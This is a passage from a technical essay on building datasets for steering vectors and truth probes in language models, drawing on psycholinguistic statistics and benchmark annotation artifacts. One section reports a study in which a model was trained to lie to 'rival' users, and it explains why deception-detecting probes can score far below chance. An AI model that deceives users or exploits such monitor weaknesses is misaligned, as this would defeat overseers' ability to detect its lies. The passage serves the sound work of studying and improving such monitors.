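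The cause is less certain. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behavior. Another possibility, suggested by Tan and colleagues, is that a dataset may mix several behaviors under one name. They found that steering tended to work well on the same datasets for Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the choice and wording of the questions probably matter a good deal. Both models are now old, and all the tests used two-choice questions, so the percentages may not hold for current models or free-form text.

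Later work suggests that the position where the researcher reads the activation also matters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), directions read at the end of the scenario text, before the question and options, had 98.3% less effect through the answer's index than directions read just before the answer.

### Names, topics and templates

Using the same name in both versions of an item cancels what the name contributes, but it doesn't balance the roles. In Keeman's college-fund scene, the brother appears in both versions but takes the money only in the angry one. If men were the wrongdoers in most angry scenes, the direction could include something about men doing wrong. The author can prevent this by making about half of the wrongdoers in every topic women.

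Counterbalancing also applies to prompts that tell a model how to behave. For each behavior, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses 20 questions with five positive and five negative system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), and keeps a separate set of questions for evaluation. Combining every question with every prompt would give 100 responses on each side, with each question contributing equally to both. Using several prompts per side also makes the resulting direction depend less on the wording of any one prompt.

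Filtering can undo this balance. *Behavioral Couplings* builds its directions from the responses it retains. If filtering left five positive responses and one negative response to a question about birds, birds would become more common on the positive side. A dataset's author should count questions and topics again after filtering, and either drop the unmatched responses or average within each question first.

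A template can affect the direction even when both conditions use it equally. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt on the same questions, varying whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer letter. For the same behavior, directions from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. With 200 to 500 examples, directions from different samples using the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99, so chance does not explain the differences. The researchers also measured different tokens for different kinds of prompt, which could have caused some of the differences.

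All seven kinds steered about equally well on average, so the template-specific parts of the direction did little harm in that test, but every test question used the same format. These parts could matter more for a probe, because anything that overlaps the probe's direction changes its score.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on the same statements inside a question asking whether they were correct. The two kinds of probe had low cosine similarity with each other, while probes trained on four differently worded questions had high cosine similarity with one another. Varying the wording of one question may therefore add little variety. A dataset meant to find a direction that works on both plain statements and questions should include both, each with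 as many true statements as false ones.

### Crossing truth with negation

The effect of the missing combinations is clearest in research on truth. Consider four statements about Berlin.

| Statement | Is it true? | Is Berlin the capital of the country named? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | No | No |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | No | Yes |
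| Berlin is not the capital of France. | Yes | No |

In the affirmative statements, the answers in the two columns always agree. A probe trained only on these could learn either whether the statement is true or whether the city and country belong together, and get the same training score. Yuan and Vlachos had this problem, called aliasing, when every successful answer was "contradiction". In the negated statements, the answers always disagree, so a probe that had learned whether the city and country belong together would misclassify all of them.

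Poulis and colleagues found nearly this result in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. At layer 8, the same probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. In the middle layers, they worked on negated statements too.

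*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had explained such failures with two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses with negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* computes the same two from its crossed design. Affirmative statements alone yield a mixture of them. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on the general direction detected simple lies with about 95% accuracy. For more realistic lies, the reported accuracy is 82% in the conference abstract and 95% in an online summary of the paper.

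Poulis and colleagues argue that this pair of directions describes a stage in the model's processing. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in activations, and the general direction explained about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the negation-dependent one. A dataset of only affirmative statements can therefore give a good truth direction at some layers, but researchers need negated statements to find out which layers those are.

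Crossing truth with negation separates only those two properties. A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction might itself combine other features, such as one that reverses in French. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule this out without testing every possible kind of text. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

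The same ambiguity affects deception monitors, with more serious consequences. A truth probe may work well on an honest model and then score far below chance on a model trained to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which aliasing alone can produce such a score, so the score doesn't by itself show that the deceptive model hides the truth or no longer represents it.

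The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the bit's value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. The user also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

| Secret bit | Speaker | Prescribed answer | Letter under this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | L |
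| 1 | Ally | 1 | K |
| 0 | Rival | 1 | K |
| 1 | Rival | 0 | L |

The code separates the answer from the token that expresses it. If K always meant 1, a probe for the prescribed answer might only detect which letter the model was about to write. Jayabahu drew a new pair of letters and a new assignment of letters to answers for every trial. As a result, the prescribed answer was almost uncorrelated with whether its letter came earlier or later in the alphabet than the other letter (correlations of −0.05 to −0.01 in the main experiments).

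Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost 1 point for deceiving an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested and a true answer on at least 99.8% of ally trials.

He then trained linear probes on the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. He trained some probes only on ally trials and others on both ally and rival trials, always with the true bit as the label. On new rival trials, the ally-only probes at the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three separately trained models. The probes trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still linearly decodable.

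### Why the two scores sum to one

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same number. If a researcher uses only these trials to train one probe to detect the truth and another to detect the prescribed answer, both are trained on the same activations and labels, so the two probes are identical.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Replacing the true bit with the prescribed answer turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so each pair of trials that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, and the reverse. Therefore

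AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

On the rival trials, an ally-only probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The labels guarantee that the two values sum to 1 whatever the model does, so Jayabahu used the measured sums only to check his code. The probe's scores are still informative about the truth, since reversing them would rank the rival trials by truth almost perfectly.

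The equation doesn't predict which label a particular probe will follow. Two other models in the study, a Llama and a Mistral, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-only probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials, even though the ally data were just as ambiguous. Even with the letter code, Jayabahu could not tell whether a reversed probe was reading the prescribed answer or the answer the model actually gave, because the two always agree when a model follows the rules perfectly.

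### The unequal amount of training data

The probes that saw both kinds of trial also had more examples (700 versus about 350). Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers of examples, and he notes that the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

The size of the training set is unlikely to explain the reversal, however. Too few examples usually make a ranking noisy, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5, but here it was close to 0 in all three training runs. The ally-only probes also reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials at earlier layers of the same network, with the same 350 or so examples. A direct test would be to train a probe on 175 ally and 175 rival trials.

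Retraining a probe for each condition can create another misleading difference. Jayabahu tested 14 instructions to deceive rivals on the same Llama 3.1 8B model. When he trained a new probe on only the ally trials for each instruction, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another instruction and kept fixed, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, but both were 100% accurate on ally trials, so validation on those trials could not have revealed which would work on rivals. A researcher comparing prompts or models should therefore report results from one fixed probe alongside those from the retrained ones.

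### What the recovered direction may represent

Because the system prompt states the bit, the successful probe could be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that require the model to infer the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varies from trial to trial. In one Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe was reading a computed result. But this model had been instructed to deceive. Jayabahu's attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit all failed, so the main result holds only for a stated bit.

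A direction that can be used to detect the truth may also have little influence on the answer. Adding one such direction to the trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related pattern with more varied kinds of truth and lying. Its probes worked across five types of truth and on most honesty benchmarks, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on lies that agree with a user's stated beliefs and on cases where the user expects false answers. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well. The low scores were near chance rather than near 0, so reversed labels alone would not explain them.

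Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have the labeled examples of deception needed to train on both contexts. Someone building a concept dataset, however, can write the missing combinations. For example, if every angry character in a set of scenes has been wronged and every calm one has been treated fairly, the labels "angry" and "wronged" match on every item. The writer can add scenes in which a wronged character stays calm and scenes in which a character is furious at someone who did nothing wrong.

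## How many items, and what they stand for

Even a carefully balanced set of angry and calm scenes contains only a few of the scenes that someone could have written. A researcher who computes a direction from that set and calls it an anger direction implies that other scenes would have given nearly the same direction. Psycholinguists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1970s, because they test a few dozen sentences and draw conclusions about a language.

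### Clark's argument

Stowe and Kaan imagine a reading experiment in which one of 16 unambiguous sentences contains the word "archaeopteryx", which few participants know. Suppose the other 15 sentences take 1,400 milliseconds on average and this one takes 1,800. The rare word then adds 400/16 = 25 milliseconds to the average for unambiguous sentences. Testing ten times as many participants would make the average more precise but would not remove the extra 25 milliseconds. Other sentences have smaller peculiarities that also shift the average.

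Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Statisticians call a variable a random factor if its values are a sample from a larger population, and fixed if they are the only values of interest. Psychologists treated their participants as a random factor and their sentences as a fixed one. That is legitimate if they draw conclusions only about those sentences. As Wolsiefer explains, such a result applies to new participants only if they receive exactly the same stimuli. Psychologists commit the fallacy when they present the result as a fact about the language.

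*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a memory researcher who averages each participant's score over a whole word list before running a test. Averaging removes the differences between words from the analysis, so the researcher can get a significant effect that disappears with another list.

### Testing across participants and across items

The usual remedy, which *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?* traces to Clark, is to analyze the same data twice. For the by-participant test, F1, the researcher averages each participant's responses in each condition, then checks whether the difference between conditions is consistent by comparing its size with how much it varies among participants. For the by-item test, F2, the researcher averages each item's responses over participants and compares the size of the difference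 with how much it varies among items.

Neither test allows for both kinds of variation at once. A statistic called F′ does, and researchers can calculate a lower bound for it from the other two:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

Suppose 40 participants read 20 items in both conditions, and F1 is 9 and F2 is 5. Both are significant (p ≈ 0.005 and p ≈ 0.04), but min F′ is 45/14, or about 3.2, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.08). Schuurman (2011) shows a more extreme case from published research, in which F1 was significant, F2 was marginal, and min F′ had a p-value of 0.195.

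Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 did so at least ten times as often as they should, and requiring both to be significant did not adequately solve the problem. The bound min F′ was usually very close to F′, but both statistics missed real effects too often when items differed little or participants responded to the treatment in much the same way.

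Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to common misunderstandings of Clark's critique. In Schuurman's summary of their argument, F1 is biased because the items in one condition may happen to be harder than those in the other, but careful matching or counterbalancing removes most of that bias, so F1 is sufficient.

Counterbalancing cancels out an item's overall difficulty, but the effect itself can also differ between items. In the earlier example with commas, leaving out the comma slowed readers by 40 milliseconds in each of the four sentences. If it had slowed them by 160 milliseconds in one sentence and not at all in the other three, the average would still be 40, even in a perfectly counterbalanced experiment, but another four sentences might show no effect.

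Most researchers now use mixed-effects models, which analyze the individual responses instead of averages. A simple version is

response = average + participant + item + (effect + participant's deviation + item's deviation) × condition + error

The mixed-effects model estimates how much participants and items vary, both in their overall level and in the size of the effect, and accounts for this variation when testing the average effect. According to *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (2025), missing data also cause fewer problems than in the older tests. The model's main advantage is that researchers can generalize to new stimuli as well as new participants.

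### Why more participants cannot replace more items

A mixed-effects model measures the uncertainty due to a small set of items, but can't reduce it. In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) calculated the power of several common designs, or their chance of detecting an effect that exists. When all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises power only up to a limit below 100%. That limit depends on the stimuli and can be low.

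In an example from Judd and colleagues, participants respond to eight stimuli, four in each condition. The true difference between the conditions is half a standard deviation, and differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variance in responses. With unlimited participants, the researcher would know the average response to each stimulus exactly, but would still be comparing only four averages with four others. A t-test on these averages has a power of at most about 20%. With 32 stimuli, the limit is about 70%.

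Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. They advise enlarging the smaller sample first, because adding ten stimuli to ten helps far more than adding ten participants to 300. They also show that giving each participant different stimuli always increases statistical power for the same number of responses. If 30 participants each respond 15 times, the experiment can use 450 stimuli instead of 15, as long as the researchers can write that many.

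### A sample of texts and a single model

A frozen model produces the same activation for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so running it again adds no information. There is also no sample of participants. In the earlier formula for the difference in means, the chance part, Δe, therefore comes entirely from the choice of texts.

To estimate its size, let T be the total variance of the pair differences, added up over all the numbers in the activation. With n independent pairs, the expected squared error of d is T/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of this error is perpendicular to the direction that endless pairs would give. If that direction has length D, its cosine with the measured one is about

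1 / √(1 + T/(n·D²))

If T is ten times D², 10 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.71, 100 pairs about 0.95, and 500 pairs about 0.99.

With very few pairs, one unusual pair can change the direction noticeably. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses five prompt pairs per concept, so each pair determines a fifth of the average. On one model, two of the five pairs for one concept disagreed with the rest, and leaving them out gave a better steering vector in 67% of the matched comparisons. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, a different two pairs stood out, and leaving them out made steering worse. So a pair isn't necessarily faulty just because one model represents it differently from the other pairs.

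The negative texts are also a sample. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyzes directions calculated from sets of concept and random examples. It proves that the variance of the difference in means falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But the proof keeps the concept examples fixed, just as psychologists had kept their sentences fixed. With 50 concept texts and a million random ones, drawing new random texts would hardly change the direction, but writing 50 new concept texts could still change it considerably.

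If six models all produce a similar direction from the same texts, this is evidence that they represent those texts similarly, but not that other texts would give the same direction. An odd phrase in one scene could affect the result in all six models, because they all read it. The models also aren't six independent observations, since they may share an architecture or much of their training data. *DiRGeo* (2026), a study of image models, tests 170 combinations of model family and representation and finds all of them above chance, but it warns against counting them as 170 independent replications, because they share images and related models.

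### Pairs from the same template

The formula for the cosine assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from one template are not. If the template contrasts "The [person] slammed the door" with "The [person] closed the door", replacing "plumber" with "dentist" changes little, and any peculiarity of door slamming appears in every pair.

Divide the variance of the pair differences into a share ρ (rho), which comes from the template, and the remaining 1 − ρ, which comes from the individual pair. This makes ρ the correlation between pairs from the same template. With k templates and m pairs from each, the expected squared error of d is

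T × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(k·m)]

More pairs per template reduce only the second term. If all k × m pairs were independent, the error would be T/(k·m). The actual error is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Suppose an author fills each of five templates with 40 sets of words, which makes 200 pairs, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 200 pairs are as informative as 200/12.7, or about 16, independent pairs. As the author adds more sets of words to the same five templates, m grows and this effective number approaches, but never exceeds, k/ρ = 5/0.3, or about 17.

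The table still uses ρ = 0.3 and the assumption that T is ten times D². The cosine is between the estimated direction and the one that infinitely many templates would give.

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Effective number | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 16 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 | 0.96 |
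| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.98 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 200 to 10,000 adds 0.01 to the cosine, whereas spreading the original 200 over 50 templates adds 0.18. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit for any nested design, in which each small unit belongs to one larger unit. Adding small units raises power only up to a ceiling, but adding large units also adds small ones.

Like a shared template, a shared topic or author can make items resemble each other and so cause clustering. If one author writes every pair, k is 1, and even a ρ of 0.1 would limit the set to the equivalent of ten pairs by different authors. The researcher also can't estimate this ρ from the set, because it contains no information about how much authors differ.

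### Checking a direction against new items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and calculating the direction for each. The researcher has to draw whole templates, not single pairs. In the example with five templates, resampling single pairs would make the variance of d look 12.7 times too small, because nearly every resample would contain all five templates in similar proportions. *DiRGeo* applies the same principle to images, drawing 2,000 resamples of the source photographs and keeping all the altered versions of each photograph together.

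With only five templates, even the correct bootstrap is unreliable. Its variance estimate is, on average, only four-fifths of the true variance, and resampling five templates with replacement can produce only 126 distinct samples. Twenty or more templates would give a much more stable estimate.

If the researcher splits the pairs at random into training and test data, every template appears in both, and a probe can succeed by recognizing details such as slammed doors rather than the concept. The researcher should instead build the direction from four templates, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each template has been held out once. Reporting all five scores is useful because an average of 0.90 could mean that four templates scored 1.00 and one scored 0.50.

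Comparing directions from different subsets can also give false confidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests how many pairs a steering vector needs. Braun calculated a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 subsets at each of several sizes and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. The cosine rose with sample size, at rates that varied by dataset, and the thesis uses 250 pairs by default. However, each subset was also part of the reference. Even if the 500 differences pointed in random directions, the average of 250 of them would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the average of all 500. Two subsets with no pairs in common would then have a cosine near zero.

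Separate subsets are still not enough if they share templates. If we split each template's 40 pairs evenly between two halves in the five-template example, the expected cosine between the halves is about 0.96. If two authors instead each write 100 pairs from five templates of their own, the sets are as large as those halves, but the expected cosine falls to about 0.60 because the comparison now includes the variation due to templates.

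In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) recommend that replications of psychology experiments use new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them, so that they can show whether the original result depended on peculiarities of the first set.

To do this for a concept direction, two authors can work from the same written definition without seeing each other's texts. If their directions have a cosine of c, the direction from both sets combined should have a cosine of about

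√(2c / (1 + c))

with the direction that endless authors of this kind would produce. For c = 0.6, this is 0.87. The estimate doesn't cover habits that both authors share. If both of them make angry characters speak in short sentences, both directions will include short sentences, and this will raise c.

The researcher should also test the direction from each author's texts on the other author's texts. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, did something similar with trained probes that distinguished eight emotions, using 80 crowdsourced texts that contained emotion words and 96 scenes that Keeman wrote without them. Probes trained on the crowdsourced texts had a near-perfect AUROC (0.999 or 1.000) on new texts from the same set, but 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes. Probes trained on the scenes scored 0.93 to 0.99 on new scenes and 0.92 to 0.96 on the crowdsourced texts. The sets differ in more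 than their emotion words, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the missing words.

### An experiment with too few scenes

Keeman also used the 96 scenes for a more demanding comparison, for which the small number of scenes was a serious limitation. The set had 12 scenes for each emotion, four on each of three topics. Grief, for example, followed a death, the end of a career or the end of a relationship. If a model represents grief itself, grief scenes on different topics should have more similar activations than scenes of different emotions. Keeman measured this as the gap between two average cosines, then shuffled the labels many times in a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

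In simulations, the test had 80% power only for gaps of 0.009 or more, but the observed gaps for most emotions were between 0.001 and 0.005. Keeman ran 48 tests, one for each emotion in each of six models, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The smallest p-values, 0.004 and 0.006, were both for grief, in two models from different families. Both would have had to be about 0.002 or lower for both to pass the correction.

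Keeman rightly says that these results are not evidence against emotion representations. The two grief results, which Keeman treats as a promising sign, are weak evidence. If all 48 tests were independent and there were no effects, at least two p-values would fall below 0.01 about 8% of the time. The tests also weren't independent, since both models read the same 12 grief scenes, and any wording those scenes happened to share could have affected both models.

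The threshold of 0.009 probably doesn't apply to all six models either. In one of the two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gap for grief was 0.154, about 17 times the threshold. A gap that large should have given a p-value far smaller than the observed 0.006. Similarities must have varied much more in this model than in the simulations, so each model needs its own power calculation.

Keeman's estimate that about three times as many scenes would be enough is too optimistic for most of the observed range. If the noise falls with the square root of the number of scenes, the number needed grows as (0.009/gap)².

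| True gap | Increase needed | Scenes per emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.2 times | 39 |
| 0.003 | 9 times | 108 |
| 0.001 | 81 times | 972 |

Adding topics can also help more than adding scenes to existing topics. Keeman suggests 12 scenes per topic instead of four. If scenes on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3, the original 12 scenes per emotion, four on each of three topics, are equivalent to about 6.3 independent scenes. Tripling them to 36 within the same topics raises this only to 8.4, and adding more could never raise it above 10. Using six topics with four scenes each raises it to 12.6 with only 24 scenes.

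Keeman took this second route in AIPsy-Affect. The paper describes the new set as four times as large, but the number of emotional scenes only doubled, from 96 to 192. By the square-root rule, this lowers the smallest detectable gap from 0.009 to about 0.006, still larger than the gaps found for most emotions. The set is better suited to telling emotional scenes from neutral ones, where the differences are much larger.

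### Controlled sentences and natural text

So far, more varied texts have meant a more reliable result, but Stowe and Kaan advise making the materials as homogeneous as possible, because variation hides small effects. Judd and colleagues point out that researchers who study face perception often edit out beards and other distinctive features, which increases statistical power but may mean that the results don't apply to people with beards.

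Critics of tightly controlled sentences make the same objection. A template such as "a person is happy" gives nearly identical differences from pair to pair, so the direction appears very precise. That precision applies to short, flat statements, which few people write outside experiments. A researcher who wants to find angry customers needs a direction that works on long messages with digressions, sarcasm and typos, but could use the template and get a narrow confidence interval around a direction that fails on such messages.

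Collecting real messages instead solves the problem of range but brings back the confounds. Angry messages probably are longer than calm ones, contain more capital letters, and come from customers with different problems. Matching can remove the differences the researcher thinks to measure, but collecting more messages won't remove the rest.

A compromise is to put the controlled contrast inside a natural text. The researcher takes a real message or story and writes two versions of one passage, leaving the rest unchanged. In a message about a late delivery, for example, one version could say that the driver left the parcel in the rain and laughed about it, and the other that the driver left it in the porch and waved. Two hundred real messages would give 200 pairs with no shared template and with contexts as varied as the messages themselves.

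This design suits language models particularly well because information moves only forward through a text. The activations are identical in the two versions up to the changed passage. If both versions of the passage have the same number of tokens, every later token also has the same identity and position, so any difference in activations there must come from what the model has carried forward from the passage. The researcher can therefore use only the activations after the passage, and a probe built from them can't rely directly on the tokens that differ.

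The rest of the message has to make sense after both versions, which rules out many real texts. A demand for a refund won't sound natural after a description of a friendly driver, so the researcher needs messages that continue with something neutral, such as an order number. Independent readers should check that both versions sound natural. The researcher still writes the most important sentences and has to match their style across the two versions, because the activations after the passage can also reflect a difference in style.

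## How the author's phrasing enters the direction

Two versions of a passage can both sound natural and still differ in ways readers rarely notice. If an author's writing habits differ between the positive and negative texts, the direction obtained by subtraction includes those differences along with the concept.

### Three pairs with the same habits

Suppose an author wants a direction for honesty and writes the answers a salesperson might give about poor products.

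| Question | Honest answer | Dishonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the coat waterproof? | No, it probably won't keep out heavy rain. | It keeps out any rain. |
| Will the battery last all day? | No, it usually doesn't last past lunchtime. | It lasts all day. |
| Is the watch solid gold? | No, it's probably not solid gold. | It's solid gold. |

Every honest answer is three words longer than its dishonest partner and opens with "No". It also contains two negations and one hedge (a word such as "probably" that weakens a claim), while the dishonest answers contain neither. These differences can arise without the author intending them, because admitting a fault usually means denying something, and people tend to soften bad news.

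To see the effect on the direction, suppose that honesty contributes 3 units to an activation, each extra word 0.25, each negation 1, each hedge 1, and an opening "No" a further 2, all in perpendicular directions. The gaps then add 0.75 units for length, 2 for negation, 1 for hedging and 2 for the opening. The cosine between d and honesty's own direction is

3 / √(3² + 0.75² + 2² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 0.70

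A probe built from these pairs would look excellent, because it scores each honest answer about 18.6 points above its partner. Suppose the coat really is waterproof. The honest answer "It keeps out heavy rain" gains 3 × 3 = 9 points for honesty. A salesperson hoping to sell a more expensive coat might instead reply, "No, it probably won't keep out heavy rain." This lie gains 0.75² + 2² + 1² + 2² ≈ 9.6 points for its style alone, so the probe ranks it above the honest answer. Adding a thousand more pairs written in the same style would give the same result.

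### Labels that half an example gives away

Researchers ran into this problem with inference datasets. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. The label describes how the new sentence relates to the caption, so nobody should be able to work it out from the new sentence alone.

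Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would give 34%. The classifier could do this because the workers had taken shortcuts. They often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", merely possible by adding a purpose or a detail, and certain by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or by deleting words. As a result of the deletions, half of the sentences with five words or fewer had to be true. The researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

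Some of the workers' habits may have come from the instructions. The example shown to every worker described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and added the purpose "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with sentences that must be true.

Having one person write both versions does not remove differences in style. In the story cloze task, each worker read four sentences of a story and wrote a fitting and an unfitting ending, which the task's designers expected to rule out such differences. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and letters. It labeled 64.5% of single endings correctly. Given both endings of a story, it identified the fitting one 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below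 the best system then available.

The average lengths were almost equal, at 8.75 words for fitting endings and 8.47 for unfitting ones, so matching length would have removed little of the difference between them. The fitting endings used more pronouns and exclamation marks, and the unfitting ones used more negative words such as "hates". People write differently when asked to write something wrong. An author of concept pairs also has two different writing tasks, such as making one character selfish and the other generous.

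Authors also have personal habits. For three datasets, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained a model to identify the most productive authors from their examples. They measured its performance with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of an author's examples and rarely attributes other people's to that author. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, F1 for the top five authors ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On MultiNLI, to which 380 people had contributed, the scores were below 0.5.

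If one person writes the positive texts and another writes the negative ones, all their personal habits of phrasing become confounds. Having each author write both sides of each pair cancels the habits that stay the same on both sides, leaving only those that change with the label.

### Six surface features

In September 2026, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how much of this problem remains in current benchmarks. Their main case is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its newer version pairs each of 790 questions with a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers computed six features of each answer:

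- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- what share of its words are hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

None of these features requires knowing the question or any facts. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, still used them to separate correct from incorrect answers with 69% accuracy and the AUROC of 0.715 mentioned earlier. The researchers kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data, so the classifier was never trained on one and tested on the other.

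Most of the signal came from negation. "No" appeared in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

HaluEval QA was far worse, with an AUROC of 0.973. It pairs a right answer with one invented by a language model, and the invented answers average 11.2 words while the right ones average 2.3. When the researchers removed the features for word count, word length and vocabulary, the AUROC dropped to 0.544. In MedHallu, which scored 0.821, the correct answer is the conclusion of a medical study and the false one comes from a language model, so the label also identifies the author. Scores this high are avoidable, since PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 0.509.

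### How Audit-Prune chooses the pairs to remove

Namjoo and colleagues also provide a procedure, Audit-Prune, that removes pairs until the six features no longer predict the label well. It compares the two answers in each pair on every feature and expresses the gap in standard deviations, so that words and negations are on the same scale. Each pair then gets the score

b = sum of |β| × |gap|

where β is the weight that the classifier gives the feature. The sum includes only features whose gap points the same way in this pair as it does on average in the whole dataset.

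Suppose correct answers tend to have more negations and more words, and the classifier gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.1. In one pair, the correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation and 1 lower on length. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because its length gap goes against the trend and adds nothing. In another pair, the correct answer is 1 standard deviation lower on negation and 1 higher on length, so the pair scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Audit-Prune would remove the first pair and keep the second, which helps offset the overall trend.

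After each removal, the procedure refits the classifier and recalculates all the scores. It stops when the AUROC reaches a chosen limit, then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that keep the AUROC within that limit. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 restored pairs, and the final AUROC was 0.528.

The scores need to be recalculated as pairs are removed. When the researchers scored all the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUROC never fell below 0.58. This is consistent with a warning from Gururangan and colleagues that deleting every false sentence containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to those instead.

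### When the negation is correct

A good objection to removing these pairs is that TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, which a correct answer often has to deny. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, for example, "nothing" is the right answer. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation should not reveal so much about which answer is correct.

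Both points can be right, because an artifact does not make any single example wrong. Gururangan and colleagues explain that the fault is in the mix of examples, and they suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead of trying to eliminate it.

If correct answers contain more negations than incorrect ones, the truth direction d contains negation, whether or not the negations are justified. An author who can write new pairs can keep the one about the mirror and add others in which the correct answer is affirmative, such as "Yes, an octopus has three hearts" against "No, an octopus has only one heart".

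Removing pairs also changes the mix of topics that a direction built from the remaining pairs would average over. The pruning by Namjoo and colleagues kept 78 of 100 pairs about general misconceptions and 13 of 15 about confusing place names, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. They describe the pruning as broad because every category keeps at least one pair.

### From benchmarks to concept pairs

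TruthfulQA and HaluEval are benchmarks, so the immediate harm is an inflated score. In one experiment, however, Namjoo and colleagues trained what are in effect probes on TruthfulQA. They ran the answers through nine frozen models and trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations, once with all 790 pairs and once with the cleaned set of 476.

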